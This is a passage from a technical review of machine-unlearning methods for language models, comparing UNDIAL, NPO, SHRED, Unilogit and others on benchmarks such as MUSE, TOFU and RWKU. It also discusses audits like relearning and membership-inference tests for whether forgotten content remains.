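Here "forget" and "retain" are the same measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, computed on the forget set and the retain set. A lower DS is better. A model that scores 0.1 on the forget set and 0.8 on the retain set has a DS of 22.4.

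The table applies this rule and three others to the five UNDIAL runs on MUSE-News, using KnowMem and utility.

| Rule | Selected run | KnowMem | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest KnowMem | 10⁻⁴, γ = 4 | 18.7 | 26.5 |
| Lowest KnowMem with at least 90% of original utility | 10⁻⁵, γ = 2 | 58.3 | 52.6 |
| Lowest deviation score | 10⁻⁴, γ = 2 | 25.9 | 30.8 |
| Smallest distance from the retrained model | 10⁻⁵, γ = 8 | 56.0 | 48.6 |

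Each rule leads to a different choice of run. The deviation score hardly separates them. All five score between 73.9 and 76.0, although some barely forgot and others lost almost half their utility. It also rewards a forget score of zero, which is lower than retraining would produce.

The choice of rule or measure can also change which method looks best. Yang and colleagues scored seven methods on TOFU with Llama 3.2 3B, once with statistical measures and once with a language model as judge. Probability-weighted gradient ascent ranked second on the statistical measures but sixth with the judge, where it scored 0.37, compared with 6.25 for the original model.

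Using the same settings for every method also makes comparisons unreliable. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared KL Min and RMU, two methods for models that read both images and text, under identical settings. Some settings favored KL Min and others favored RMU. The paper recommends searching for settings separately for each method.

*Forget What Comes Next* compares whole trade-off curves between forgetting and utility, built from about 2,400 settings, because *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared code base and benchmark, found that the selection criterion can change the ranking of methods. It summarises each curve by the area under it. Forgetting runs from 0 for the original model to 1 for the retrained one, and utility is a fraction of the original model's. If a method's best runs reach forgetting of 0.5 with utility of 0.9, and forgetting of 1 with utility of 0.6, the area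 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

The area removes the need to pick one run, but areas are comparable only after equally thorough searches, because extra runs can raise the area without any change to the method. By this formula, the five UNDIAL runs have an area of 0.65. Adding a hypothetical run with forgetting of 0.6 and utility of 0.8 would raise it to 0.74.

The results also depend on how forgetting is measured. In the same study, no method that kept more than two thirds of the original utility forgot as much as the retrained model on MUSE-News questions. When forgetting was measured by word-for-word copying, the best method reached the retrained model's level with 91% of its utility.

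### Mixing weights instead of training again

Yang and colleagues propose a search method that takes less compute. They train two unlearned models that differ only in their random seed, then average the weights of the better one with those of the original model. A binary search finds the best mixing proportion, and a second search finds the proportion for mixing the result with the other unlearned model. Each trial needs an evaluation but no training.

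For BS-T on TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B, this took 1.5 GPU-hours instead of 5.0 for seven tuning runs, and the overall quality score rose from 8.06 to 8.23. On MUSE-News, BS-T's combined memorisation score fell from 24.8 to 21.3 and utility rose from 43.9 to 48.7. The TOFU gain may be slightly overstated, because the search selects on a measure that is also part of the quality score.

Mixing in the original weights undoes part of the unlearning, so a practitioner can adjust its strength after training by changing the proportion of original weights. Looking for the missing points between the UNDIAL runs at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ this way would take little compute, but the approach remains untested for methods with a fixed target.

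### A sweep to start from

The following plan for UNDIAL takes eleven runs. Before the first run, the experimenter writes down the selection rule and sets aside separate questions for the final evaluation.

1. Measure the forgotten tokens' starting probabilities and choose γ from the odds formula. About 3 is a sensible start for imitating a retrained model, and about 10 for suppressing the text.
2. Keep the target, positions, batch size, epochs, retain weight and seed fixed. Run learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and save a checkpoint after every epoch. Extend the range if every run forgets too little or too much.
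3. Find the two neighbouring rates between which the model goes from too little forgetting to too much, and add two runs between them.
4. At the best rate, try two other values of γ. Change the batch size only after this, and then tune the learning rate again.
5. Repeat the chosen setting with two new seeds.

*Forget What Comes Next* reports that an UNDIAL run on MUSE-News takes 76 minutes on two A100 GPUs, so eleven runs would take about 28 GPU-hours.

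Experiments should record the measures below and a measure of general text quality for every checkpoint. The utility questions should not overlap with the retain texts used in training. On TOFU, *Forget What Comes Next* found that UNDIAL and NPO scored higher on utility than the original model because their training data included answers that were also in the test.

| Measure | Too little forgetting | Too much forgetting |
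|---|---|---|
| Probability of forgotten tokens | Close to its starting value | Far below that of similar tokens in unseen text |
| Copying and question scores | Above the retrained model's | Below the retrained model's |
| PrivLeak | Strongly negative | Strongly positive |
| Sample answers | Contain the forgotten facts | Empty, repetitive or garbled |

If no retrained model exists, unseen texts of the same kind and questions about invented facts can provide rough reference values. With or without a retrained model, a drop in the abilities the model should keep is a warning, because a badly chosen target can damage the model before it has forgotten enough.

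The signals can also conflict within one run. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and γ = 4, UNDIAL matched the retrained model on VerbMem, fell 15 points below it on KnowMem, and still had a PrivLeak of −96.9. A lower learning rate would probably raise KnowMem, but it would also increase copying and would not improve PrivLeak. Changing the target or the edited positions then makes more sense than continuing the sweep.

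## How target-based and gradient-based methods compare in tests

Beating a badly tuned rival is weak evidence that a method is better, so the strength of any comparison depends on who ran it and how they chose the rival's settings. Five groups have run head-to-head tests relevant to target-based methods.

| Tests by | Method they propose | Models | Settings for the rival methods |
|---|---|---|---|
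| Dong and colleagues | UNDIAL | GPT-Neo 125M, Llama 2 7B | Varied GA's and NPO's epochs on GPT-Neo, copied published results on MUSE |
| Vasilev and colleagues | Unilogit | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Started from the original papers, tuned some further |
| Hu and colleagues | SHRED | 1B to 8B | Reran all in one framework, describe no search |
| Block and colleagues | Temper-Then-Tilt | Llama 3.1 8B | Tuned each for forget quality on two random seeds |
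| *Forget What Comes Next* | PINT | 1B to 7B | Searched about 2,400 settings over all methods |

PINT trains the model's internal representation of the preceding text to be statistically independent of the next token, so it is neither a target method nor a form of gradient ascent. Every group has a stake in its own method, but the last two have none in whether UNDIAL beats NPO, so their results count as outside tests of that question. Vasilev and colleagues are only partly outsiders, because UNDIAL is the closest rival to their own method, Unilogit.

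The last three groups all used OpenUnlearning, which provides standard versions of the methods and shared evaluation code. This makes their scores easier to compare, but an odd choice in one of its implementations would affect all three. OpenUnlearning's version of UNDIAL can also train on retain texts, which the original does not use.

### Memorised text

Dong and colleagues compared methods on the Extraction Challenge set at similar levels of remaining memorisation. The table shows results at two of these levels for the smallest GPT-Neo. Repetition measures how often the model's text repeats itself.

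| Method | Extraction likelihood | Text quality (MAUVE) | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.202 | 0.718 | 0.035 |
| GA, 3 epochs | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.163 |
| NPO, 1 epoch | 0.114 | 0.685 | 0.077 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 0.010 |
| GA, 5 epochs | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.990 |
| NPO, 2 epochs | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.138 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 0.005 |

When extraction likelihood is roughly halved, NPO and UNDIAL have similar text quality, while GA has already lost most of its text quality. At stronger forgetting, NPO's text quality collapses, while UNDIAL keeps more than half of the original model's.

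The NPO result, however, comes from only two runs. One more epoch took its MAUVE score from 0.685 to 0.026, and the results table has no scores in between. A lower learning rate or a checkpoint partway through the second epoch might have forgotten more than the first run without collapsing. Dong and colleagues say that NPO can match UNDIAL with careful tuning. The test therefore shows that it is easy to train NPO too far, but not how well NPO could perform at its best.

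Perplexity, a common measure of fluency, would have given the opposite ranking. It was 65.6 for UNDIAL at γ = 10 and 3.4 for GA after five epochs, and lower values normally indicate more fluent text. GA's perplexity was low because the model repeated "the" over and over, which is very predictable.

On MUSE-News, Dong and colleagues found a better trade-off curve for UNDIAL than for GA and NPO, even when GA and NPO had a retain loss. But they took the GA and NPO results from the benchmark's own paper. Vasilev and colleagues ran all the methods themselves. These are their runs with a retain loss and the most similar utility:

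| Method | VerbMem | KnowMem | Utility | Share of the way to the retrained KnowMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.6 | 63.3 | 55.0 | 0% |
| GA | 41.2 | 56.5 | 51.8 | 23% |
| NPO | 47.0 | 57.6 | 51.2 | 19% |
| UNDIAL, γ = 2 | 42.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 17% |
| Unilogit | 39.5 | 54.3 | 52.0 | 31% |
| Retrained model | 20.3 | 33.9 | 52.3 | 100% |

Unilogit does best, and UNDIAL has no clear advantage over GA with a retain loss, but the gaps are small. Unilogit leads GA on KnowMem by 2.2 points, which is less than the unexplained utility gap between Unilogit's two runs at the same learning rate. All four methods also fall well short of the retrained model, so the table is weak evidence of which would do best at stronger forgetting.

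SHRED reaches the retrained model's level of copying on MUSE-News, with a VerbMem of 0.202 against 0.208. In doing so, it reduces retained knowledge to 0.389, about 70% of the original utility, compared with 0.550 for the retrained model. In *Forget What Comes Next*, plain gradient ascent reached the retrained model's level of copying with 83% of the original utility. Training differed between the two studies, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. But neither method uses retain texts, and a thorough search evidently found settings at which gradient ascent did not collapse.

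Hu and colleagues also tested MUSE-Books, where the forget set consists of Harry Potter books, and Hubble, a set of 8-billion-parameter models pretrained from scratch. One of the Hubble models was trained without the forget set. Otherwise, retrained models exist only for content added by fine-tuning. SHRED and Hubble share three authors. Each cell gives the forgetting score (lower means less remembered) and then utility.

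| Method | MUSE-Books | Hubble, facts | Hubble, literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.594 / 0.669 | 1.000 / 0.501 | 0.197 / 0.501 |
| GA | 0.030 / 0.196 | 0.394 / 0.503 | 0.176 / 0.505 |
| GradDiff | 0.219 / 0.372 | 0.988 / 0.500 | 0.174 / 0.502 |
| NPO | 0.250 / 0.446 | 0.964 / 0.503 | 0.184 / 0.502 |
| SimNPO | 0.298 / 0.512 | 0.835 / 0.499 | 0.226 / 0.496 |
| SHRED | 0.237 / 0.519 | 0.113 / 0.512 | 0.176 / 0.505 |
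| Retrained model | 0.289 / 0.745 | 0.119 / 0.515 | 0.169 / 0.515 |

SHRED's clearest win is on the Hubble facts, where it almost matches the retrained model. GradDiff and NPO have barely changed, with scores of 0.988 and 0.964 and utility intact. Their settings seem to have been too weak, so the size of SHRED's lead is uncertain. On the Hubble literature, GA and SHRED have identical scores, but there was little to forget because the original model was already close to the retrained one. On MUSE-Books, SimNPO matches SHRED on utility and is closer to the retrained model on forgetting, though both methods lose much of the knowledge they were meant to retain.

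Unilogit's strongest results come from a test at eBay, where several of its authors work. The task was to forget one seller's listings while keeping those of other sellers. The table shows how much of a listing's second half the model could complete, first for the forgotten seller and then for neighbouring items. All the unlearning runs shown used a retain loss.

| Method | 66 items | 387 items | 1,065 items |
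|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.6 / 72.0 | 89.3 / 80.8 | 48.9 / 58.1 |
| GA | – | 20.4 / 67.5 | 44.0 / 52.5 |
| NPO | 50.6 / 67.1 | 13.4 / 75.0 | 41.0 / 51.7 |
| SimNPO | – | 0.3 / 68.1 | – |
| UNDIAL | 64.3 / 69.0 | 15.1 / 75.9 | 39.2 / 50.2 |
| Unilogit | 52.7 / 71.6 | 0.2 / 78.2 | 31.5 / 55.6 |

UNDIAL and NPO perform about equally for the two larger sellers. Unilogit is ahead for all three sellers, and for the smallest, another of its runs reached 10.2 on forgetting and 62.5 on neighbouring items. Vasilev and colleagues say that one SimNPO run matches Unilogit's trade-off curve for the middle seller. The SimNPO run in the table forgot just as much but scored 10 points lower on neighbouring items. Its loss on the forgotten listings was 33.6. If this is a per-token average, it is almost three times the loss of a uniform guess over the vocabulary (11.8), and a method without an endpoint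 would be expected to overshoot in this way. The data are private, and most methods have only one or two runs per seller.

### Facts about people

UNDIAL does worst on RWKU. The table shows Vasilev and colleagues' runs, which used no retain texts. For UNDIAL, it gives the run with the most forgetting.

| Method | Forget probes (lower is better) | Neighbouring facts | Reasoning | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
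| Original model | 68.4 | 77.5 | 43.2 | 62.3 |
| GA | 39.3 | 74.0 | 43.0 | 62.8 |
| NPO | 19.3 | 60.0 | 43.2 | 63.2 |
| UNDIAL | 56.9 | 73.2 | 41.9 | 59.8 |
| Unilogit | 20.4 | 65.7 | 41.9 | 63.3 |

Plain gradient ascent beats UNDIAL in every column. UNDIAL's small shift may have limited forgetting, so a larger γ might narrow the gap.

Unilogit and NPO forget about equally, but Unilogit keeps 5.7 points more on neighbouring facts and loses slightly more on reasoning. GA also comes close to Unilogit, as Vasilev and colleagues acknowledge. GA had a forgetting score of 39.3 and scored 74.0 on neighbouring facts. A straight line between the original model and this Unilogit run gives 70.3 on neighbouring facts at the same forgetting score. The real Unilogit curve may bend above that line, but there is no reason in these figures to prefer Unilogit when moderate forgetting is enough. GA and NPO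 had one run each, with settings from earlier papers.

On the same benchmark, Hu and colleagues' GA run lowered the forgetting score from 80.1 to 8.1 but also cut utility from 63.5 to 24.5, whereas Vasilev and colleagues' run left general abilities almost untouched. The base models differed slightly (Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B), but differences in how hard and how long each group trained are the more likely cause. Either study alone would give a misleading picture of gradient ascent.

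In Hu and colleagues' RWKU test, SHRED scored 27.7 on forgetting, where lower is better, and 56.5 on utility. NPO kept more utility (60.5) but produced much less forgetting (50.6). CEU, a baseline trained with retain texts, beat SHRED on both measures, with 26.5 and 58.2. CEU stands for cross-entropy unlearning and is probably the CE-U method described earlier, which would mean that another target-based method outperformed SHRED in this test.

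In an independent test on TOFU, Block and colleagues tuned each method's settings for forget quality and averaged the results over five trials. Their utility score is the harmonic mean of ROUGE-L on retained authors, real authors and world facts.

| Method | Forget quality, 5% | Utility, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.000 | 0.875 | 0.000 | 0.950 |
| NPO | 0.793 | 0.713 | 0.185 | 0.521 |
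| SimNPO | 0.745 | 0.786 | 0.536 | 0.840 |
| UNDIAL | 0.016 | 0.653 | 0.000 | 0.927 |
| Temper-Then-Tilt | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.671 | 0.899 |

UNDIAL's forget quality is below 0.05 on both tasks, so its models are statistically distinguishable from the retrained one. On the 10% task, the selected run hardly changed the model. The probability of retained answers fell only from 0.991 to 0.971, so stronger settings might have done better. Weak settings cannot explain the low forget quality on the 5% task, which was only 0.016 even though ROUGE-L on retained authors fell from 0.995 to 0.470. SimNPO was better on forget quality and utility together.

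One possible reason is that the selection rule favors methods whose level of forgetting keeps changing during training. A run of NPO or SimNPO passes through many levels of forgetting, and a search guided by forget quality can pick settings that stop it near the retrained model. UNDIAL instead settles at a level determined by its target. However, measuring forget quality requires a retrained model, so a practitioner without one could not tune NPO this way, and the gap may be smaller in practice.

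*Forget What Comes Next* tuned UNDIAL's shift size and learning rate, and on some benchmarks its retain loss. The search over all methods took roughly 2,000 GPU-hours. PINT's area under the trade-off curve averaged 0.95, and none of the six older methods, including UNDIAL, averaged more than 0.90.

The largest gap was on a test for traces of random noise added to a model's inputs during pretraining. PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's original utility, compared with 63% for the best older method. Each method had only nine runs on this test.

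SHRED's utility on TOFU looks excellent at first. It was 0.637, with an average probability of 0.055 for the forgotten answers, compared with 0.557 and 0.294 for NPO. But Hu and colleagues also break the utility score down by type of question, and here SHRED has a clear loss:

| Probability of the correct answer | Original | Retrained | SHRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained authors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
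| Real authors | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| World facts | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

SHRED reduced the model's probability for answers about the retained authors by a quarter, but gains on the other two rows made up for this in the combined score. Hu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on invented authors had crowded out real knowledge and that unlearning restored some of it. For example, the SHRED model could name the author of *Train to Pakistan*, while the original and retrained models could not. This recovery may be welcome, but it departs from the retrained model's behavior. Someone who needs to preserve knowledge about the retained authors would prefer CEU, which kept the probability for those answers at 0.99.

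### Larger and repeated requests

A deployed model will face more than one deletion request. Dong and colleagues repeated two tests from MUSE, one with larger forget sets and one with successive requests. UNDIAL kept reasonable utility as the forget set grew, while GA and NPO dropped sharply. Over successive requests, UNDIAL's utility stayed above 0.4, while that of the other methods fell close to zero, even with a retain loss.

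These results favour UNDIAL the most, and they fit the mechanism, since a method without an endpoint can do more damage with every request. But Dong and colleagues again copied the GA and NPO results and trained UNDIAL with LoRA, so part of the difference may come from LoRA if the copied runs updated all the weights. They also discuss only utility, which a model would also keep if it forgot less with each new request.

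Hu and colleagues measured forgetting and utility over three rounds on TOFU, with 2, 10 and then 20 authors to forget, each set including the previous one. By the third round, utility had fallen by 0.08 with SHRED and by about 0.15 with both NPO and RMU, a method that redirects internal representations. SHRED's forgetting score stayed close to the retrained model's.

The advantage is real but modest, and the test had only three rounds. Each round also repeated the training on all the earlier authors, so the test did not measure a common problem in which a later request brings back something the model had already forgotten. A developer who has deleted the earlier texts, as the law may require, could not repeat that training.

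### Data, memory and running time

*Forget What Comes Next* timed each method on the same hardware within each benchmark. The times are for training only.

| Method | Retain texts | Needed from the original model | TOFU, 10% | MUSE-News | MUSE-Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | No | Nothing | 20 s | 23 min | 31 min |
| GradDiff | Yes | Nothing | 31 s | 41 min | 60 min |
| SimNPO | Usually | Nothing | 60 s | 41 min | 60 min |
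| UNDIAL | Optional | Full distribution at each forget position | 38 s | 76 min | 73 min |
| NPO | Optional | Probability of the forget text | 84 s | 81 min | 120 min |

UNDIAL took two to three times as long as GA and was faster than NPO on every benchmark. Block and colleagues found the same order with an 8-billion-parameter model. On the 10% task, GA took 47 seconds per epoch, UNDIAL took 97 and NPO took 114. Their classifier trained in 7.4 seconds once they had stored the model's internal states.

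UNDIAL and NPO both need the original model's outputs, usually from a frozen copy that doubles the memory for weights. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the two copies take about 280 gigabytes. Either method can use stored outputs instead. For MUSE-News, at two bytes per number, NPO would store about 1.6 megabytes because it needs only one number per forget token, while UNDIAL would store 51 gigabytes because it needs full distributions. Unilogit's refreshed target doesn't need the original model's outputs, but its retain loss on MUSE-News did.

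UNDIAL and SHRED are attractive in practice mainly because they can run without retain texts. NPO can too, but its utility drops sharply. In Vasilev and colleagues' ten-epoch runs on MUSE-News, NPO's utility was 7.7 without a retain loss and 50.6 with one at the same learning rate.

SHRED needs no retain texts, but it trains for much longer. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a run on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter model took two to four hours, roughly 200 to 400 times as long as UNDIAL's 38 seconds, although on a slower GPU. Runs with the 7-billion-parameter MUSE models took 8 to 16 hours. If suitable retain texts are easy to find, collecting them may well take less time than the extra training.

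### Which advantages hold up

Tests outside the original paper did not reproduce UNDIAL's reported trade-off advantage over tuned gradient methods. UNDIAL was level with GA and NPO on MUSE-News and most of the eBay data, behind both on RWKU, and behind NPO and SimNPO in forget quality on TOFU. The evidence for its stability is stronger, since the training curves, the strong-forgetting runs on GPT-Neo and the tests with successive forgetting requests all match the behavior expected from its loss function. UNDIAL is therefore most useful to someone who cannot monitor a run closely or has no retrained model to help choose a stopping point. For someone with a retain set and time for a proper hyperparameter search, SimNPO or NPO is at least as good a starting point.

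Unilogit and SHRED have stronger results than UNDIAL, but those results come from the papers that proposed the two methods. Unilogit's lead is small on MUSE-News and large on data that outside researchers can't examine. SHRED's lead varies considerably by benchmark. Both methods still need an independent test in which every method is tuned equally.

The comparisons between target-based and gradient-based methods are all limited by model size, since none goes beyond 8 billion parameters. The contrast between UNDIAL and NPO at strong forgetting comes from a model with only 125 million. UNDIAL did less damage to larger versions of that model, but Dong and colleagues didn't test competing methods on them, so NPO might also be less fragile at those sizes.

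The kind of content also matters. WMDP is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, with a separate set of texts to unlearn from, called forget texts. SHRED reduced accuracy on its cybersecurity questions by only about 3 to 5 points. Hu and colleagues found that only 46% of the correct answers shared a keyword with the forget texts, and when they read five of these matches, only one involved the same knowledge. A method that edits next-token probabilities in a text has little effect on facts the text doesn't contain.

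Methods that change internal representations are less restricted in this way. PINT lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the same questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its general knowledge score by only 0.2 points. Such methods are more promising for removing a whole field of knowledge than any target method tested so far.

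## Checking whether the content is gone

Most forgetting scores in these comparisons come from the forget texts or from direct questions about them. A model can do well on both and still hold the content in its weights, where a little fine-tuning or a different question can recover it. An acceptance test therefore has to cover more than the text the model was trained to forget.

### Relearning

Hu and colleagues took models that had unlearned TOFU's 10% forget set and fine-tuned them for 200 steps on 40 of that set's 400 question-answer pairs. They then measured how much the average probability of the forgotten answers rose.

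| Model | Rise | Rise beyond the retrained model's |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.05 | – |
| SHRED | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| RMU | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The retrained model is the right baseline because part of any rise comes from new learning. A model trained on the 40 pairs learns those 40 answers, the style of the other answers, and some facts that help it guess more of them. The retrained model never saw the forget set, so its whole gain of 0.05 comes from this new learning. In an unlearned model, only the gain above 0.05 suggests that knowledge survived. SHRED still shows some excess, about a quarter of NPO's and a sixth of RMU's.

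If the score covers all 400 questions, a model that starts near zero would gain almost 0.1 just by recalling the 40 training pairs perfectly. A cleaner test would score only the other 360.

The NPO and RMU figures also need some caution. Hu and colleagues say that both models gave the forgotten answers a probability near zero before the fine-tuning, but their main results list probabilities of 0.29 for NPO and 0.82 for RMU. A probability of 0.82 cannot rise by 0.67, so the relearning test must have used a different version of at least the RMU model. Any different version may have kept less utility than the one in the main results.

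The attack was mild, since someone who has the weights can train for longer and try several learning rates. A practitioner should do the same and plot the whole curve for both models. If no retrained model exists, the practitioner can get a rough baseline by fine-tuning the original model on 40 invented facts and measuring how much its score rises on the other invented facts.

### Membership inference

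Relearning requires access to the weights, but membership inference needs only the model's probabilities. An attacker uses them to try to tell whether a text was in the training data. MUSE uses an attack called Min-K% Prob, which averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a text. Even these tokens tend to have fairly high probabilities in a memorised text, so a high average suggests that the text was in the training data.

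Since PrivLeak is the relative difference between the attack's AUC on the unlearned and retrained models, the AUC behind any score is:

AUC = AUC of the retrained model × (1 + PrivLeak/100)

The table uses the retrained model's AUC of 0.47 from the original benchmark. The SHRED row comes from Hu and colleagues, and the other rows from Vasilev and colleagues.

| MUSE-News | PrivLeak | AUC | Utility |
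|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −99.8 | 0.001 | 55.0 |
| UNDIAL, 10⁻⁵, γ = 4 | −99.7 | 0.001 | 53.0 |
| Unilogit, 8.75 × 10⁻⁶ | −99.7 | 0.001 | 52.0 |
| UNDIAL, 10⁻⁴, γ = 4 | −96.9 | 0.01 | 26.5 |
| SHRED | −12.2 | 0.41 | 38.9 |
| NPO without a retain loss | +57.4 | 0.74 | 7.7 |
| Retrained model | 0.0 | 0.47 | 52.3 |

At low learning rates, UNDIAL and Unilogit left the forget articles as easy to identify as before, although the models copied them noticeably less. This can happen because AUC depends only on how texts rank against each other. If the probability of the least likely words falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in the forget articles but is 0.01 in unseen articles, the attack still separates the two groups perfectly, and the AUC doesn't change until the groups overlap.

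SHRED did far better, but the shape of its target may not be the reason. Vasilev and colleagues trained on 889 articles for ten epochs with a batch size of 32, or about 280 steps if each article counts as one example. SHRED's successful runs took roughly 10,000 steps with small batches, and its run with batches of 32 barely changed PrivLeak either. On MUSE-Books, SHRED's score only changed from −57.5 to −37.9.

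SHRED may also do especially well against this attack, because the low-probability positions it edits include the tokens that Min-K% Prob averages. The positions it leaves unedited may still carry traces of memorisation, so an attack based on the average loss, or on the most predictable tokens, might still recognise the articles. An auditor should run at least two attacks that use different parts of the text.

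RWKU's membership test measures the loss on texts about the forgotten people. The original model's loss was 2.1, and UNDIAL left it at 2.2 to 2.3 in all four runs. Unilogit's milder run raised it to 3.4, while the loss on texts about other people rose only from 2.2 to 2.4. Without a retrained model for comparison, it is unclear whether 3.4 is too low or too high.

### Rephrased and related questions

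A model may also stop answering one question and still answer its neighbours. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, built a benchmark called UGBench to test this on 13 methods. If the model has to forget who Prince Charles's son is, UGBench also tries the following:

- the same question in other words
- the same question with "Charles Philip Arthur George" as the name
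- the reverse question, about Prince William's father
- a question that needs the fact as a step, such as the birthday of Prince Charles's son

The table shows the probability of the correct answer on TOFU's 5% task with Llama 2 7B, in percent. WHP is a version of the *Who's Harry Potter* method that uses only the reinforced model.

| Method | Original questions | Rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|
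| Instruction in the prompt only | 90.2 | 64.2 |
| NPO | 84.4 | 61.5 |
| WHP | 80.7 | 53.4 |
| ULD | 97.8 | 64.0 |
| PERMU | 39.0 | 31.6 |
| Retrained model | 14.6 | 12.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that existing methods generalise poorly. But the models trained with NPO, WHP and ULD had hardly forgotten the original questions, and they scored lower, not higher, on the rephrased ones. Wang and colleagues had adjusted the learning rates so that all methods kept similar utility, which probably made several of them too weak. A proper test of generalisation would first train with each method until the model matches the retrained model on the original questions, then compare scores on the rephrased ones.

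Their more informative test tracked the rank of the first word of the correct answer from layer to layer in models unlearned with gradient ascent. The word rose rapidly in the middle layers and was still near the top at the end. A model can therefore score low on its final output while its earlier layers still compute the answer. They plot this only for gradient ascent, so it would be worth running the same check on a target-based model.

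PERMU, their own method, is target-based. It finds the words in the question to which the model's loss is most sensitive and adds random noise to their internal representations, so the model no longer recognises the subject. It then subtracts a tenth of the clean prediction from the noisy one. If "Ron" had probability 0.90 in the clean prediction and 0.05 in the noisy one, its target entry would be 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.90, or −0.04. Negative entries made models collapse in the tests of PROD, but PERMU stayed stable, possibly because it trains with a retain loss.

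The problem extends to whole texts. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) generated passages that become more likely under a model after brief training on the forget set but differ from it in wording and content. Their motivating example is fan fiction derived from a forgotten novel. They unlearned the forget set with NPO and RMU, then applied common forgetting measures to both the forget set and the generated passages. In 61.1% of cases, the two averages differed by more than half a standard deviation, usually with less apparent forgetting on the generated passages.

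Whether that is a failure depends on the request. Someone who wants a particular document deleted isn't entitled to the removal of everything a model could infer from it, but a developer removing dangerous knowledge also cares about those inferences. Two sets of texts can also score differently before unlearning, so each set's score needs to be compared with its own starting value.

### Answers that have become too unlikely

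Unlearning can reveal an answer by making its probability unusually low. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, turned 84 of TOFU's forget questions into multiple-choice questions and identified the option with the lowest probability under the model. After NPO, when that probability was very small, the option was frequently the correct answer. An attacker could therefore recover the answer by choosing the least likely option. The correct options were paraphrases, so the suppression had spread beyond the exact training text.

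NPO also made words from the forget set less likely in unrelated text. A model that forgets that someone is a carpenter should still be able to write "carpenter" elsewhere. Scholten and colleagues measured the probability of these words in Wikipedia passages. On average, it was 0.12 lower than in a model trained only on the retain set, and for a considerable number of words it dropped from near 1 to near 0.

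In their alternative, partial model collapse, the model writes several answers to each forget question, a scoring rule favours those with little resemblance to its original answer, and the model trains on one of these. It never trains on the forgotten answers as given. Training also includes a retain loss. Neither side effect appeared, though some of the resulting answers were gibberish.

This part of the study compared only NPO with partial model collapse, so we have to infer its relevance to target distributions from the targets themselves. Suppose a quiz offers "Ron" and "Neville" as answers, and the original model gave "Neville" a probability of 0.0001. Editing only the logit of "Ron" raises the probability of "Neville" at most tenfold, to 0.001.

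| Target | Ron | Neville | What gives "Ron" away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 3 | 0.31 | 0.0007 | Far more likely |
| Shift of 10 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | Less likely |
| Uniform level for "Ron" | 0.00003 | 0.001 | Far less likely |
| Complete removal | 0 | 0.001 | Impossible |
| Uniform over all tokens | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | Nothing |

A shift of ln(0.90/0.0001), or 9.1, would make the two names equally likely. No fixed shift works for every question, because the gap varies. Flattening the top candidates, as PALU does, hides the answer if the wrong options are among the flattened tokens. Averaging over replacement names should also hide it, since the real answer is then treated like any other name. RKLD subtracts a multiple of the reinforced model's gain and can make the answer less likely than the alternatives. A prompted teacher mainly changes how a reply begins, so the correct option may well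 remain the most likely one.

These are properties of the targets, and trained models often fall well short of them. The practitioner has to run the quiz on the finished model and count how often it ranks the correct option first and how often it ranks it last. If the model is guessing among four options, each should happen in about a quarter of the questions.

Damage to unrelated text depends more on which positions a method edits. UNDIAL and Unilogit edit every position, so they risk damaging more ordinary vocabulary than SHRED or PALU do.

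In multiple-choice tests, a preference for one answer position can look like an admission of ignorance. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to questions on hazardous biology, and models unlearned with gradient-ascent methods chose it very often. They chose the fifth option nearly as often when it read "I like the weather in California", because they had developed a preference for the last position. With the options in random order, the model unlearned with NPO chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18%, close to the 20% expected by chance.

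Checking only the model's top answer can miss leaks too. Scholten and colleagues drew 100 answers to each question and scored the one closest to the truth. An answer with a probability of 0.01 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws. They also forced replies to begin with "The answer is:", which undid much of the apparent forgetting in a model that had only learned to say "I don't know".

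Some traces of unlearning can be detected without knowing the forgotten topic. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to tell a model from its unlearned version, using four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters that had unlearned WMDP with RMU or NPO. Accuracy could exceed 90% even on replies to unrelated prompts, and detection was more reliable from the models' internal activations than from their text. An attacker who finds such traces knows which models are worth a relearning attack.

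The classifiers had examples from both versions of the same model, which few outsiders would have. A retrained model would also differ from the original, so a detectable difference does not prove that unlearning failed. But it means a developer can't count on keeping the unlearning secret. The experiments did not include UNDIAL, Unilogit or SHRED.

### Whether a plausible false answer counts as success

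Researchers disagree about what the model should say in place of the forgotten answer. One TOFU question asks for the birth date of the invented author Rajeev Majumdar, which is June 9, 1951. The retrained model answers August 12, 1971. SHRED's answer is March 25, 1951. Hu and colleagues count this as a success because the model behaves like one that never saw the author.

By that standard, the example is weaker than it looks, because SHRED's answer has the right year. This could be a coincidence, but SHRED leaves half of the positions unedited, and if the year was among them, training would have preserved the memorised prediction. Scoring the parts of a date separately would show how often this happens.

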